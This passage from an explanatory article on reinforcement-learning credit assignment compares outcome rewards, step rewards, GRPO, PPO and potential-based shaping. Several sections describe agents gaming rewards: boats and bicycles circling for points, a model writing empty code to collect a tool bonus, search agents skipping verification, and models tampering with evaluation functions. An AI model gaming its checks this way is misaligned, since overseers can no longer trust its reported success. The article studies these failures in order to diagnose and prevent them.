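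The crudeness of the label explains much of this. On the same chain, the requirement changes as follows if the judge reports something more precise:

| What the learner sees | Variance of the noise | Trajectories needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| A random 0 or 1 for each step | about 1/4 per step | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those numbers | about H/4 | H³/ε² |
| A single label of 0 or H | about H²/4 | H⁴/ε² |

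Ren and Xie compare their H⁴ with an earlier lower bound of order H³ for step labels, and conclude that using outcome labels instead multiplies the number needed by H. The earlier bound comes from a different family of problems. On this chain, the number is multiplied by H if the judge reports an exact sum of the noisy step rewards, and by H² if the judge reports only 0 or H. A designer who can't get step labels may still gain a lot by asking for a finer score, such as how many tests passed instead of whether a report was acceptable overall.

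These formulas describe how requirements grow, but they aren't suitable for deciding how many labels to collect. The constant in the H⁴ lower bound is tiny. With 40 stages and 102,400 trajectories, the fewest the proof allows for that horizon, the bound guarantees only that the average loss is at least about 0.005 points out of 40.

It would also be a mistake to compare the exponents directly, because the papers scale the total reward differently. In Ren and Xie, a perfect trajectory can earn H points. In Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, it earns at most 1. Suppose a 20-stage job must come within 5% of the maximum. On the first scale ε is 1 point out of 20, and H⁴/ε² is 160,000. On the second ε is 0.05, and H³/ε² is 3.2 million, so the bound with the smaller exponent asks for 20 times as many trajectories. Converted to the second scale, H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε². (The converted bound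 covers only jobs in which no step is worth more than 1/H of the total, while the other two allow one step to carry all of it.)

Sometimes the learner doesn't even get a score, only a judge's preference between two trajectories. The usual model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, assumes that the judge prefers the first with probability

e^(γR₁) / (e^(γR₁) + e^(γR₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the true totals and γ measures how consistently the judge picks the better one. Ren and Xie show that their algorithm still works for additive goals if it fits the step rewards to preferences. They describe the dependence on H as unchanged up to constants of the preference model, but those constants also depend on H. For 20 stages and γ = 1, they multiply the guaranteed number of trajectories by almost a billion. Even the most favorable γ, about 0.12, gives a factor of about 1,800, and this factor grows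 as H². A judge who picks almost at random gives little information per comparison. One who almost always picks the better trajectory gives little information about how much better it was. Nobody has shown that the factor is unavoidable, but the guarantee doesn't support treating preferences as a cheap replacement for scores.

### Goals that need every stage to succeed

For the all-success goal, no polynomial in H is enough. Ren and Xie use a chain with two options per stage, one right and one wrong, and a label of 1 only if every choice is right. The learner gets n labeled trajectories from a coin-flipper. For any learning method, there is some set of right answers for which the average loss is at least

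¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)),

where a perfect policy scores 1.

The proof compares two possible sets of right answers. All but two trajectories get a 0 in both cases, so the data can distinguish the sets only if it includes one of those two winning trajectories. Each attempt has a 2 in 2^H chance of producing one. If the learner is more likely to choose the wrong option than the right one at even one stage, it fails at least half the time.

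To bring the loss below 1/8, the learner therefore needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 stages. With step labels, it could learn the right option at all 20 stages from one trajectory, because a label of 1 means the chosen option was right and a 0 means the other one was.

| What the judge reports for a 20-stage job | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| Whether each choice was right | 1 |
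| How many choices were right | at most 21, if the designer picks them |
| Whether every choice was right | more than 262,144 from a coin-flipper |

The last figure is an underestimate. After 262,144 random attempts, there is about a 22% chance that a winning trajectory has turned up, and without one the learner is almost certain to guess wrong. Getting the average loss below 1/8 takes about 2.2 million attempts. Choosing the trajectories helps little, since trying each combination no more than once still takes 524,288 attempts on average to find a winning one.

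C_sa is only 2 in this example, so every option at every stage appears in about half the data. But the data lack the winning combination of options, and C_traj is 2^H. Data from a fairly competent agent would change this. If the agent picked the right option nine times in ten at each stage, about 12% of its trajectories would succeed, and a few dozen trajectories would almost certainly include a success.

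Ren and Xie use two coefficients to separate combining rules that a learner can handle from those it can't. Both compare two candidate sets of step rewards, r and r′, and take the worst pair. The first, the reward process coefficient, measures how much the final score hides:

κ = largest value of [sum over steps of E(r_h − r′_h)²] / E(R − R′)².

Here E is the average over the data, and R and R′ are the trajectory scores that the two candidates predict. A large κ means that two very different sets of step rewards predict almost the same scores. For all-success, if two candidates disagree at every stage, the top of the fraction is H. Their scores differ on only two of the 2^H trajectories, so the bottom is 2/2^H and κ is at least H × 2^(H−1). This bound is 12 for three stages and about 10.5 million for twenty.

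The second, the Bellman inverse coefficient, measures what the learner loses when it works backwards from the end of a trajectory to estimate the value of each action:

χ = largest value of [sum over steps of E(r_h − r′_h)²] / [sum over steps of E(T_h − T′_h)²].

T_h is the learner's target for the value of the action at step h, calculated from that step's reward and the predicted value of what follows. For an additive goal, T_h is the reward plus the later value. The later value cancels when the learner compares two candidates, so χ is 1. For an all-success goal, T_h is the reward times the later value. If the agent has only a 1% chance of getting the later stages right, a difference of 1 in this step's reward changes T_h by only 0.01. This is why stage one mattered so little for the clumsy agent in the three-stage job.

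For scores between 0 and 1, the number of trajectories in their guarantee grows in proportion to κ × H² × C_sa + χ × H⁴. The learner must know the rule that combines the steps, and the rule must be smooth and linear in the result of the later steps. Judging a trajectory by its best or worst step breaks the second condition. A game that ends at the first loss also breaks it, because the rule jumps at that loss. In such a game, a player who earns 1, 1 and −1 finishes with the same score as one who earns 0.1 ten times, so the learner can't tell them apart from the score alone.

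### Why the results don't conflict

Outcome labels are no worse than step labels, up to polynomial factors, when the goal is additive and the coverage number is modest. This guarantee doesn't cover the all-success chain, which has good state-action coverage but isn't additive. An additive goal with poor coverage can be just as hard to learn from outcome labels, as Chen and colleagues show with a two-step example.

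In their example, the agent knows exactly where its actions lead, and each step reward follows a simple formula with d unknown parameters. With step labels, about d²/ε² trajectories are enough. With only the sum of the two rewards, the number needed to get within 0.1 of the best policy grows exponentially with d. The proof shows that learning from the sum is as hard as a known problem where the score is flat except near one hidden direction. That problem is hard because, in many dimensions, almost every direction the agent might try is far from the hidden one.

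This is consistent with their positive result, because C_cov in such problems must also grow exponentially with d. There are too many different actions for any manageable dataset to cover. With step labels, the agent doesn't need to cover them all, because it can use the formula to work out the reward of an untried action from the rewards of those it has tried. Adding the two rewards together removes the structure that makes this possible.

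For a real task, it therefore helps to check first whether the goal is additive, and then whether the data contain the actions a good policy would take. A language model has too many possible outputs for the data to cover them all, so the second check is whether the model that produced the data already does the right thing reasonably often.

Recording whether anything has failed makes the all-success goal additive, but it also worsens coverage, raising C_sa from 2 to 2^20. An agent that chooses by coin flip reaches stage 20 without a failure only once in 524,288 attempts on average, so its data still contain almost nothing about the right choice there. An agent that can see failures as they happen and choose its own actions needs at most 20 attempts, because each failure shows it the right option at that stage and it can repeat everything that worked before.

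## Training on the outcome alone

The default way to use a final score is to give it as the reward at the last step, give zero reward at every earlier step, and let the learning algorithm divide the credit among the steps. This doesn't require knowing which steps matter, and the goal doesn't have to be a sum of step rewards. The algorithms differ in how they divide the credit, and each has some mixture of bias and variance. Averaging over more trajectories reduces the variance but not the bias.

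### Waiting for the score

The most direct algorithm is the Monte Carlo policy gradient, also called REINFORCE. The agent finishes a trajectory, and the algorithm then changes the policy's parameters by

R(τ) × [∇ log π(s₁, a₁) + … + ∇ log π(s_H, a_H)],

where ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. Every action in the trajectory gets the same multiplier, the final score. Averaged over many trajectories, these updates point in exactly the direction that raises the expected score fastest, so the method has no bias.

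Its weakness is variance. Suppose the coin-flipping agent in the additive three-stage job has one parameter per stage, which sets the log-odds of picking B. The stage-one parameter then moves by +0.5 times the score if the agent picks B at that stage, and by −0.5 times the score if it picks A. The average move is +0.75, which is correct because B is better there. But moves from single trajectories range from −1.5 (for A, B, A) to +3 (for B, B, A), with a variance of 2.56.

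Subtracting a baseline from the score removes much of this scatter without changing the average. With the mean score of 3 as the baseline, the variance falls to 0.31. All of the remaining variance comes from the choices at stages two and three. If the learner used each action's true advantage, every trajectory would move the stage-one parameter by exactly 0.75.

### Learning from forecasts

Temporal-difference learning gets closer to true advantages by training a second model, the critic, to forecast the final result from each situation. An action's credit is the change in the forecast:

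δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

When only the outcome is rewarded, r_t is 0 until the last step. In the chess example, where the program's estimate falls from 60% to 35%, δ is −0.25. Luck later in the game doesn't affect δ, which keeps its variance low, but any error in the critic biases it. An untrained critic that puts every position at 50% gives δ = 0 for every move except the last, which gets all the credit or blame.

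The critic's errors also take time to correct. If each δ updates only the situation just visited, news of the outcome travels back one step per trajectory, and the first situation in a 64-step task learns nothing until the 64th pass. (RUDDER, a method that splits final scores into step rewards, comes with a proof that delay slows this correction exponentially.)

Eligibility traces pass the final score back to earlier situations faster. Each situation has a trace that rises by 1 when the agent visits it and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. Each δ then updates the forecast for every situation in proportion to its trace. At λ = 0, only the forecast for the latest situation changes. At λ = 1 with no discounting, the δs from a situation onward add up to R − V(s), the final score minus the forecast, so errors in the later forecasts cancel. Values of λ in between mix the two. At λ = 0.9,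 again with no discounting, the final δ has 12% of its full weight for a situation 20 steps back and 0.1% for one 64 steps back.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much one batch of data can change the policy, usually computes advantages with the same kind of mixing. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) set λ to 1 − 1/(αH), which rises with the task length H. The full result then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first step regardless of task length, or about 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5.

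Discounting reduces variance by making distant results count for less, but it also changes the goal. At γ = 0.99, a result 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its value, so 0.01 points now outweighs a whole point then. For a result 500 steps away to keep half its value, γ must be about 0.9986. Wei and colleagues don't discount when they train language models.

| Method | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
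| Monte Carlo policy gradient | None | High, since each action's credit includes the luck of the whole trajectory |
| Temporal differences, λ = 0 | High until the critic is accurate | Low |
| Eligibility traces, λ between 0 and 1 | Smaller as λ rises | Larger as λ rises |
| Discounting, γ below 1 | Favors early results over late ones | Lower, since late results count for less |

### Comparing attempts at the same task

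A critic for a language model is usually another large model, which is expensive to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The agent attempts the same task G times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. In the version without rescaling, every token of attempt i gets the advantage

Adv_i = R_i − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives every token in a successful attempt +0.75 and every token in a failed attempt −0.25, including the tokens in its correct steps.

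Comparing attempts can still reinforce a correct step that also appears in failed attempts. Suppose the task is to repair software, and five of the eight attempts reproduce the bug before editing any code. If those five include both successes, the habit's total credit is 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75, and the update makes the habit more likely. If by bad luck they include only one success, the total is 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25, and the update discourages a good habit. This luck evens out over enough groups of attempts.

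The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here gives +1.73 and −0.58. With one success in eight it gives +2.65 and −0.38, so rescaling puts extra weight on tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always passes. Rescaling can hurt training when scores are continuous. On a simulated pendulum with 25 steps, Wei and colleagues found that scores varied hundreds of times more in some groups than in others. Rescaled training did worse because it gave groups with almost identical scores as much weight as groups with very different scores.

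The length of an attempt can also distort the weights. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure on the same household task. Some training software treats each turn as a separate training example, so the failure supplies more than three times as many examples as the success. If all eight attempts had those lengths, the two successes would contribute 2 × 14 × 0.75 = 21 units of encouragement and the six failures 6 × 50 × 0.25 = 75 units of discouragement. The two totals would be equal if each attempt counted once.

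### One verdict for 23,000 tokens

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known evidence that outcome-only training can work. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, R1-Zero learned without human-written reasoning examples. Simple rules set the rewards by checking whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Zhang puts the average length of R1's answers to such problems at about 23,000 tokens, so a single reward can train a very long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek also tried models that score each step but abandoned them, partly because they invited reward hacking.

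R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, faults that a check on the final answer can't detect. To fix them, DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, rewarded it for sticking to one language, and later trained it on human preferences. R1-Zero is therefore the clean evidence for outcome-only training, but it was trained under favorable conditions. A program could check the answers, an attempt required only generating text, and the model could already solve some of the problems.

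### Agents that take dozens of turns

Agents that browse, search or operate a computer face longer tasks, and each attempt takes more compute, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard way to train them. Wei and colleagues tested it on a small language model that works in a computer terminal, with rewards based on hidden tests of the machine's final state. Attempts averaged 26 to 30 turns. The table shows average scores on two benchmarks after 200 updates. The score before training was 18.0%.

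| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO and GRPO both learn from the final reward alone, and at the largest batch size this outcome-only training more than doubled the score. PPO's critic helped only when there were few attempts per update. PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO, which has no critic, with 512, and it used roughly a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

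Several 2026 methods keep the outcome reward but spread it less evenly, with large reported gains. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 96.9% success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps, for a method that mixes whole-attempt credit with comparisons between matching steps. The published GRPO score for a model of the same size is 72.8%. But whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9% in the same set-up as the new method, so more than half of the 24-point gap came from other differences between the experiments. Comparisons between steps alone reached 84.6%.

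*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite the turns it found useful, and gives more weight to cited turns that recur only in successes or only in failures. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, the method beat the best competing methods by 8.5 points with a smaller model and 5.6 points with a larger one. The test has 83 questions, so the leads are about seven and five questions.

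Finer credit assignment may mainly shorten training. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) reports that its method reached performance comparable to GRPO's on ALFWorld about 110 training steps sooner. But *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) finds that GRPO fails when tasks are long and a large share of the actions are poor, because almost every trajectory then contains both good and bad actions.

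### Damage to stages already learned

In *Temporal GRPO*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training harms the correct steps of failed attempts. They trained robot-control models on tasks with ordered stages, such as grasping an object, carrying it and putting it down. In one experiment, they used groups of attempts that had all completed the same early stages and first differed at a later one. They measured how often the robot completed each stage before and after an update. Ordinary GRPO made the robot worse at the early stages it had already mastered.

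The damage is a little surprising, because if all eight attempts grasp the object and two go on to succeed, the net credit for the grasp is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. But no two grasps are identical, so the update still encourages two of them and discourages six for reasons unrelated to grasping. Random changes to a skill that already works are likely to make it worse. The experiment also left out groups in which some attempts fumble the grasp, and those groups would teach the robot to grasp better. It therefore demonstrates the damage but doesn't show that GRPO erodes early skills over a whole training run.

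Temporal GRPO avoids the damage by comparing attempts one stage at a time. For each stage, it compares only the attempts that reached that stage and applies the resulting advantage only to the actions in it. Early stages then changed little, and the largest improvement came at the stage where the attempts had diverged. The method needs a detector for when each stage is complete. In these experiments, the detector read the simulator's internal state.

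On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of two-armed robot tasks, Temporal GRPO succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 46.4% for ordinary GRPO and 38.3% before reinforcement learning. Credit assignment explains only part of that difference, since SimpleVLA-RL, which also learns from final success or failure, reached 68.8% with its own recommended settings.

### Does the signal weaken in proportion to the number of turns?

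Many researchers think outcome rewards become less informative as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports this pattern in a survey of 1,547 papers. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one.

We can check this on the three-stage job by keeping the coin-flipping agent and the baseline of 3, and inserting 97 routine turns whose choices don't affect the score. Each routine turn adds noise to the update but no signal. The update's variance, divided by the square of its average size, rises from 2 to 99, so an equally accurate update takes about 50 times as many trajectories. The signal-to-noise ratio uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so it gets only about 7 times worse, although there are 33 times as many turns. In Zhang's own formula, variance grows in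 proportion to the number of turns, which at 100 turns would make the ratio 10 times worse, not 100 times worse.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, tested the effect of routine turns. Their agent had to choose the right door at a few points, with up to 50 irrelevant choices for each one that mattered. They compared whole-trajectory credit with credit from a perfect critic, which gives routine turns zero. The critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times higher than that of whole-trajectory credit when every turn mattered, and 17.4 times higher when one in 51 did. This increase is close to the square-root growth their theory predicts.

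The effect on training was much smaller. When one turn in 51 mattered, training with whole-trajectory credit took about twice as many steps as training with a critic to reach the same performance. The critic in this comparison was a rougher one, which estimated values by running extra attempts from the situations the agent visited. When every turn mattered, the two methods took about the same number of steps. Pernot and Retault conclude that the disadvantage of doing without a critic depends on the share of turns that matter, not on trajectory length alone. Nobody has yet measured that share for real language-model agents.

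Wei and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the variance of the Monte Carlo update grows at most in proportion to the horizon. They also measured the variance relative to the squared signal for GRPO on a simulated running robot. This ratio rose 28-fold as the task went from 5 actions to 200, but only doubled between 25 and 200.

For all-success goals, however, difficulty grows much faster than in proportion to length, because the signal also shrinks. For the agent that picks B nine times in ten, B's lead at stage one falls from 0.81 points with three stages to 0.14 with 20 and 0.0013 with 64. Going from three stages to 64 makes the task about 21 times longer and the signal more than 600 times weaker. The number of turns is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows how many of them can make the whole task fail.

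### Reinforcing whatever succeeds

Outcome-only training makes an action more likely if it appears more often in successes than in failures, whatever the reason. Eight blind guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options produce two successes on average. GRPO gives an advantage of +0.75 to every token of the bad reasoning before those two lucky guesses. Later attempts will correct this, unless the bad reasoning affects the score as little as deleting the log file did. If a shortcut passes the final check with less effort than honest work does, more training makes the shortcut more common.

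*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a shortcut of this kind in agents that answer questions by searching the web. A typical question sets several conditions that the answer must meet. As GRPO training went on, the agents made fewer searches and tended to answer from the last few links in the chain without checking the other conditions. By the end, they cited fewer pages than they had before reinforcement learning. The outcome reward couldn't discourage this, because a correct answer earned the full reward whether or not the agent had checked it.

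The same behavior would be dangerous in medicine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) considers an agent that questions a patient and then chooses an action. Its reward is the value of that action minus a small penalty for each question. According to the paper, the agent may learn to decide after one question, or to escalate most cases without gathering the evidence, since either policy can score well on average. If the patient recovers, a careless diagnosis earns the agent at least as much reward as a careful one, and more if it asked fewer questions.

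For alignment, this means a high success rate is evidence about what the check measures, but little evidence about how the agent succeeds.

### When to rely on it

Outcome-only training is a sound choice when attempts take little time and compute, the final check is trustworthy, and the agent already succeeds sometimes. It takes many attempts because good steps can be told apart from lucky ones only by averaging. The check must be trustworthy because the agent will learn to exploit its gaps. Early successes matter because GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a group whose attempts all get the same score provides no learning signal.

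| Agent's success rate | Chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

Training on the outcome alone can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* reports large gains on long tasks that the model had almost never solved before training. Designers can also make early successes more common. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, replay the opening of a successful attempt and let the agent take over from there. On a tool-use benchmark, agents learned more when they began close to the end of the task. The method needs at least one successful attempt and an environment that can replay it.

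In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) recommends diagnosing trouble from its symptoms. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) adds that, with long outputs, the size of the updates can jump suddenly just before training collapses. The table combines these warning signs with the failures described above.

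| Sign | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stays at zero | No attempt succeeds, or the checker misreads correct answers | A few attempts, scored by hand |
| The reward is above zero but success stops improving | The task is out of reach, or most groups have identical scores | The share of groups with mixed results |
| The reward rises while results on separate tests fall | Reward hacking | The highest-scoring trajectories |
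| The agent's actions become repetitive | Updates too noisy to tell useful actions from redundant ones | The variety of actions within each group |
| The size of the updates jumps | High variance | The number of attempts per update |
| The agent searches or checks less while its score holds steady | A shortcut | Successes that skipped a necessary step |
| The agent gets worse at an early stage | Blame from later failures | Completion rates for each stage |

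The reward curve can look normal in several of these cases. To detect a shortcut, people usually have to read successful trajectories, which they have less reason to inspect than failed ones.

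## Adding intermediate rewards by hand

When almost every attempt fails, an agent rewarded only for outcomes has almost nothing to learn from. Designers often respond by also rewarding apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. This can greatly speed up learning, but it also changes the goal unless the designer chooses the added rewards so that they cancel out.

*SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents to complete tasks by calling software tools, is a typical case. Four failed attempts at the same task would all score 0, so *SpeechGym* adds 0.1 points for each tool call that runs successfully and subtracts 0.1 for each that fails. The four attempts might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Their average is 0.125, which gives the first an advantage of +0.175 and the second −0.225, so training favors the failed attempt that got furthest.

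A successful tool call doesn't always bring the agent closer to completing the task, though. Suppose each successful call earns 0.1 points and completing the task earns 1. An attempt that makes 12 successful but useless calls and then fails earns 1.2 points (ignoring a small discount), while one that completes the task with a single call earns 1.1.

### How a bonus changes the goal

If B(τ) is the sum of the bonuses along a trajectory, training now maximizes the expected value of R(τ) + B(τ), so a point of B counts as much as a point of R. Training will favor a policy that does worse than another on R if it more than makes up the difference on B. This is how bonuses lead to reward hacking. The learning algorithm is working correctly when this happens, and the agent needn't intend to cheat, because the error is in the reward.

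An agent trained without bonuses for progress can still learn to exploit shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. The models exploited them at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both released in 2025. R1-Zero's training included no such bonuses. Still, each bonus added gives an agent something else to exploit, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

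### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent first had to learn to balance, a stage Randløv (1998) describes in a Danish physics magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each moment the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean, and its only feedback was a punishment when it fell. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 meters. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

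The next task was to balance and also reach a goal 1,000 meters away. An agent that wobbles about at random will practically never get there, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding toward the goal. In their first experiments they didn't penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

Suppose the agent earns one point for each meter it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 meters, it gets 60 meters closer on one side and moves 60 meters away on the other, so it earns 60 points. After 17 laps it has earned 1,020 points, more than it would get for riding all the way to the goal. Riding a bicycle in circles of a suitable size is also very stable, so the agent had little reason to stop.

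About 20 years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train agents to balance and reach the goal without shaping. Whether a task needs bonuses therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### The boat

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets beside the route but not for moving along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on this score, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

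The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward given to the agent, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. The mistake was to use that score as a measure of progress without testing it. Points for hitting targets had done no harm among human players, most of whom wanted to finish the race regardless of points.

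### Empty code

A language-model agent did something similar in *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The agent was meant to answer questions about images by writing and running code. When the researchers trained an existing model directly with reinforcement learning, its early code was often faulty, and it gradually stopped writing code and gave short, direct answers instead.

They then added a bonus for using code. The model began to write code that ran, but with further training it settled on exactly one block of code per question, typically containing only placeholder comments.

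The bonus came from an earlier system by an overlapping team. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, had defined the total reward as

R = accuracy + format + (tool bonus, if the answer is right and the model used a tool).

Requiring a right answer doesn't limit the bonus to useful code. A model that can already answer correctly without code can add an empty block, which has no risk of crashing, and still get the bonus.

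The bonus had worked in the original system, where the tool zoomed in on part of an image. Accuracy on V*, a test of fine visual detail, rose from 71.2% to 90.1% over the whole training procedure. The bonus may have been harder to earn there without useful tool use, because a zoom always returns something to look at. Hong and colleagues dropped the bonus. They first trained their model on worked examples of good tool use, then used reinforcement learning with rewards only for accuracy and format.

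### Paying bonuses only for right answers

Bonuses are even easier to exploit when an agent can collect them with a wrong answer. Verma trained a small search agent on a reward that summed several terms. One was F1, which measures how well the answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, and others covered the agent's behavior, such as whether it backed up its answers with sources. By step 1,000, the total reward had climbed to about 0.50, while the share of exactly right answers had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later collapsed as answers grew too long. Doubling the length limit didn't help, and Verma concluded that reweighting the terms would only have moved the exploit elsewhere.

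The repair was to multiply the behavioral terms by a factor that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonuses − penalties),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The factor is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when the answer is fully right. Verma also tried removing the behavioral terms completely, and that run collapsed too, with the agent making far more searches than it needed. These are one person's experiments, but they are evidence that the bonuses were doing something useful. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, use a simpler version to train a model that judges long answers. It earns credit for choosing the right tools only if its final judgment is correct.

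This kind of gate fails when the agent is almost never right, as the voice agents were when they needed the bonuses, because the bonuses then almost never apply. The gate also still lets the agent trade success for bonuses. If a success scores 1, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time without bonuses averages 0.9, while one that succeeds 70% of the time and gets a bonus of 0.5 with each success averages 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05.

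Keeping the bonuses small limits how much they can lower the success rate. Suppose the bonuses for a success total between 0 and b, and the best possible success rate is p*. A policy with that rate earns at least p*, and a policy with success rate p earns at most p(1 + b). The policy that earns the most therefore has a success rate of at least p*/(1 + b). That is 91% of the best possible rate for b = 0.1, but only 67% for b = 0.5.

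### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without any such trade. The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation that estimates how promising it is. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

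the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one. Without discounting, riding 60 meters closer earns 60 points and riding 60 meters away costs 60.

To see why this leaves the goal alone, add up the bonuses along a trajectory. The agent values a reward at step t at γ^(t−1) times its size, so the total is

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(H−1)[γΦ(s_{H+1}) − Φ(s_H)],

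where s_{H+1} is the situation after the last action. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves

γ^H Φ(s_{H+1}) − Φ(s₁).

If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever the task ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₁), whatever the agent does. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) states that in tasks of fixed length, the bonuses therefore shift every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. The rest of the ranking is also unchanged.

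The same cancellation works from any point in the middle of a trajectory. The bonuses from situation s onward total −Φ(s), so Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s) and the advantage of every action is unchanged.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the conditions: the potential must be bounded and equal 0 at the end, and the bonus must use the same discount factor as the return. Because the potential ends at 0, an attempt that gets most of the way and then fails loses all the bonus it collected, whereas the voice agents could keep their points for tool calls.

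Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy in some environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If bonuses aren't differences in potential, two routes between the same two situations can earn different total bonuses. In an environment where the real goal slightly favors the route with the smaller total, the bonus reverses the choice. A designer who knows the environment well may still find a bonus of another kind that does no harm there.

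### Three checkpoints in a loop

Suppose a boat can circle through three checkpoints indefinitely. One designer gives it 1 point each time it reaches a checkpoint. Another assigns the checkpoints potentials of 0, 1 and 2, with no discounting.

| Move | Plain bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint to second | +1 | +1 |
| Second to third | +1 | +1 |
| Third back to first | +1 | −2 |
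| One lap | +3 | 0 |
| A hundred laps | +300 | 0 |

If finishing the race is worth 10 points, an agent given the plain bonus earns more by circling for four or more laps than by finishing. A larger prize only increases the number of laps needed, so without a time limit or discounting, no prize is large enough to make finishing the better choice. With the potential-based bonus, circling earns nothing, so the agent earns more by finishing.

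Discounting is easy to get wrong. At γ = 0.9, the correct bonuses are 0.9, 0.8 and −2. With discounting, they add up to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. If the designer forgets the γ in the bonus and gives 1, 1 and −2 to an agent that discounts, a lap is worth 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = +0.28. The agent is then rewarded for circling again, because the loss comes last and is discounted most.

Another common fix is to reward each checkpoint only once, which ends the loop. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can still change which trajectories are preferred. Suppose the boat finishes 90% of the time if it skips the checkpoints and 70% of the time if it visits all three. If finishing earns 10 points and each checkpoint earns 1, skipping them earns 9 points on average and visiting them earns 7 + 3 = 10, so the boat scores higher with the route that finishes less often.

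### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about how policies rank, but a bad potential can still make a particular training run reach a worse policy.

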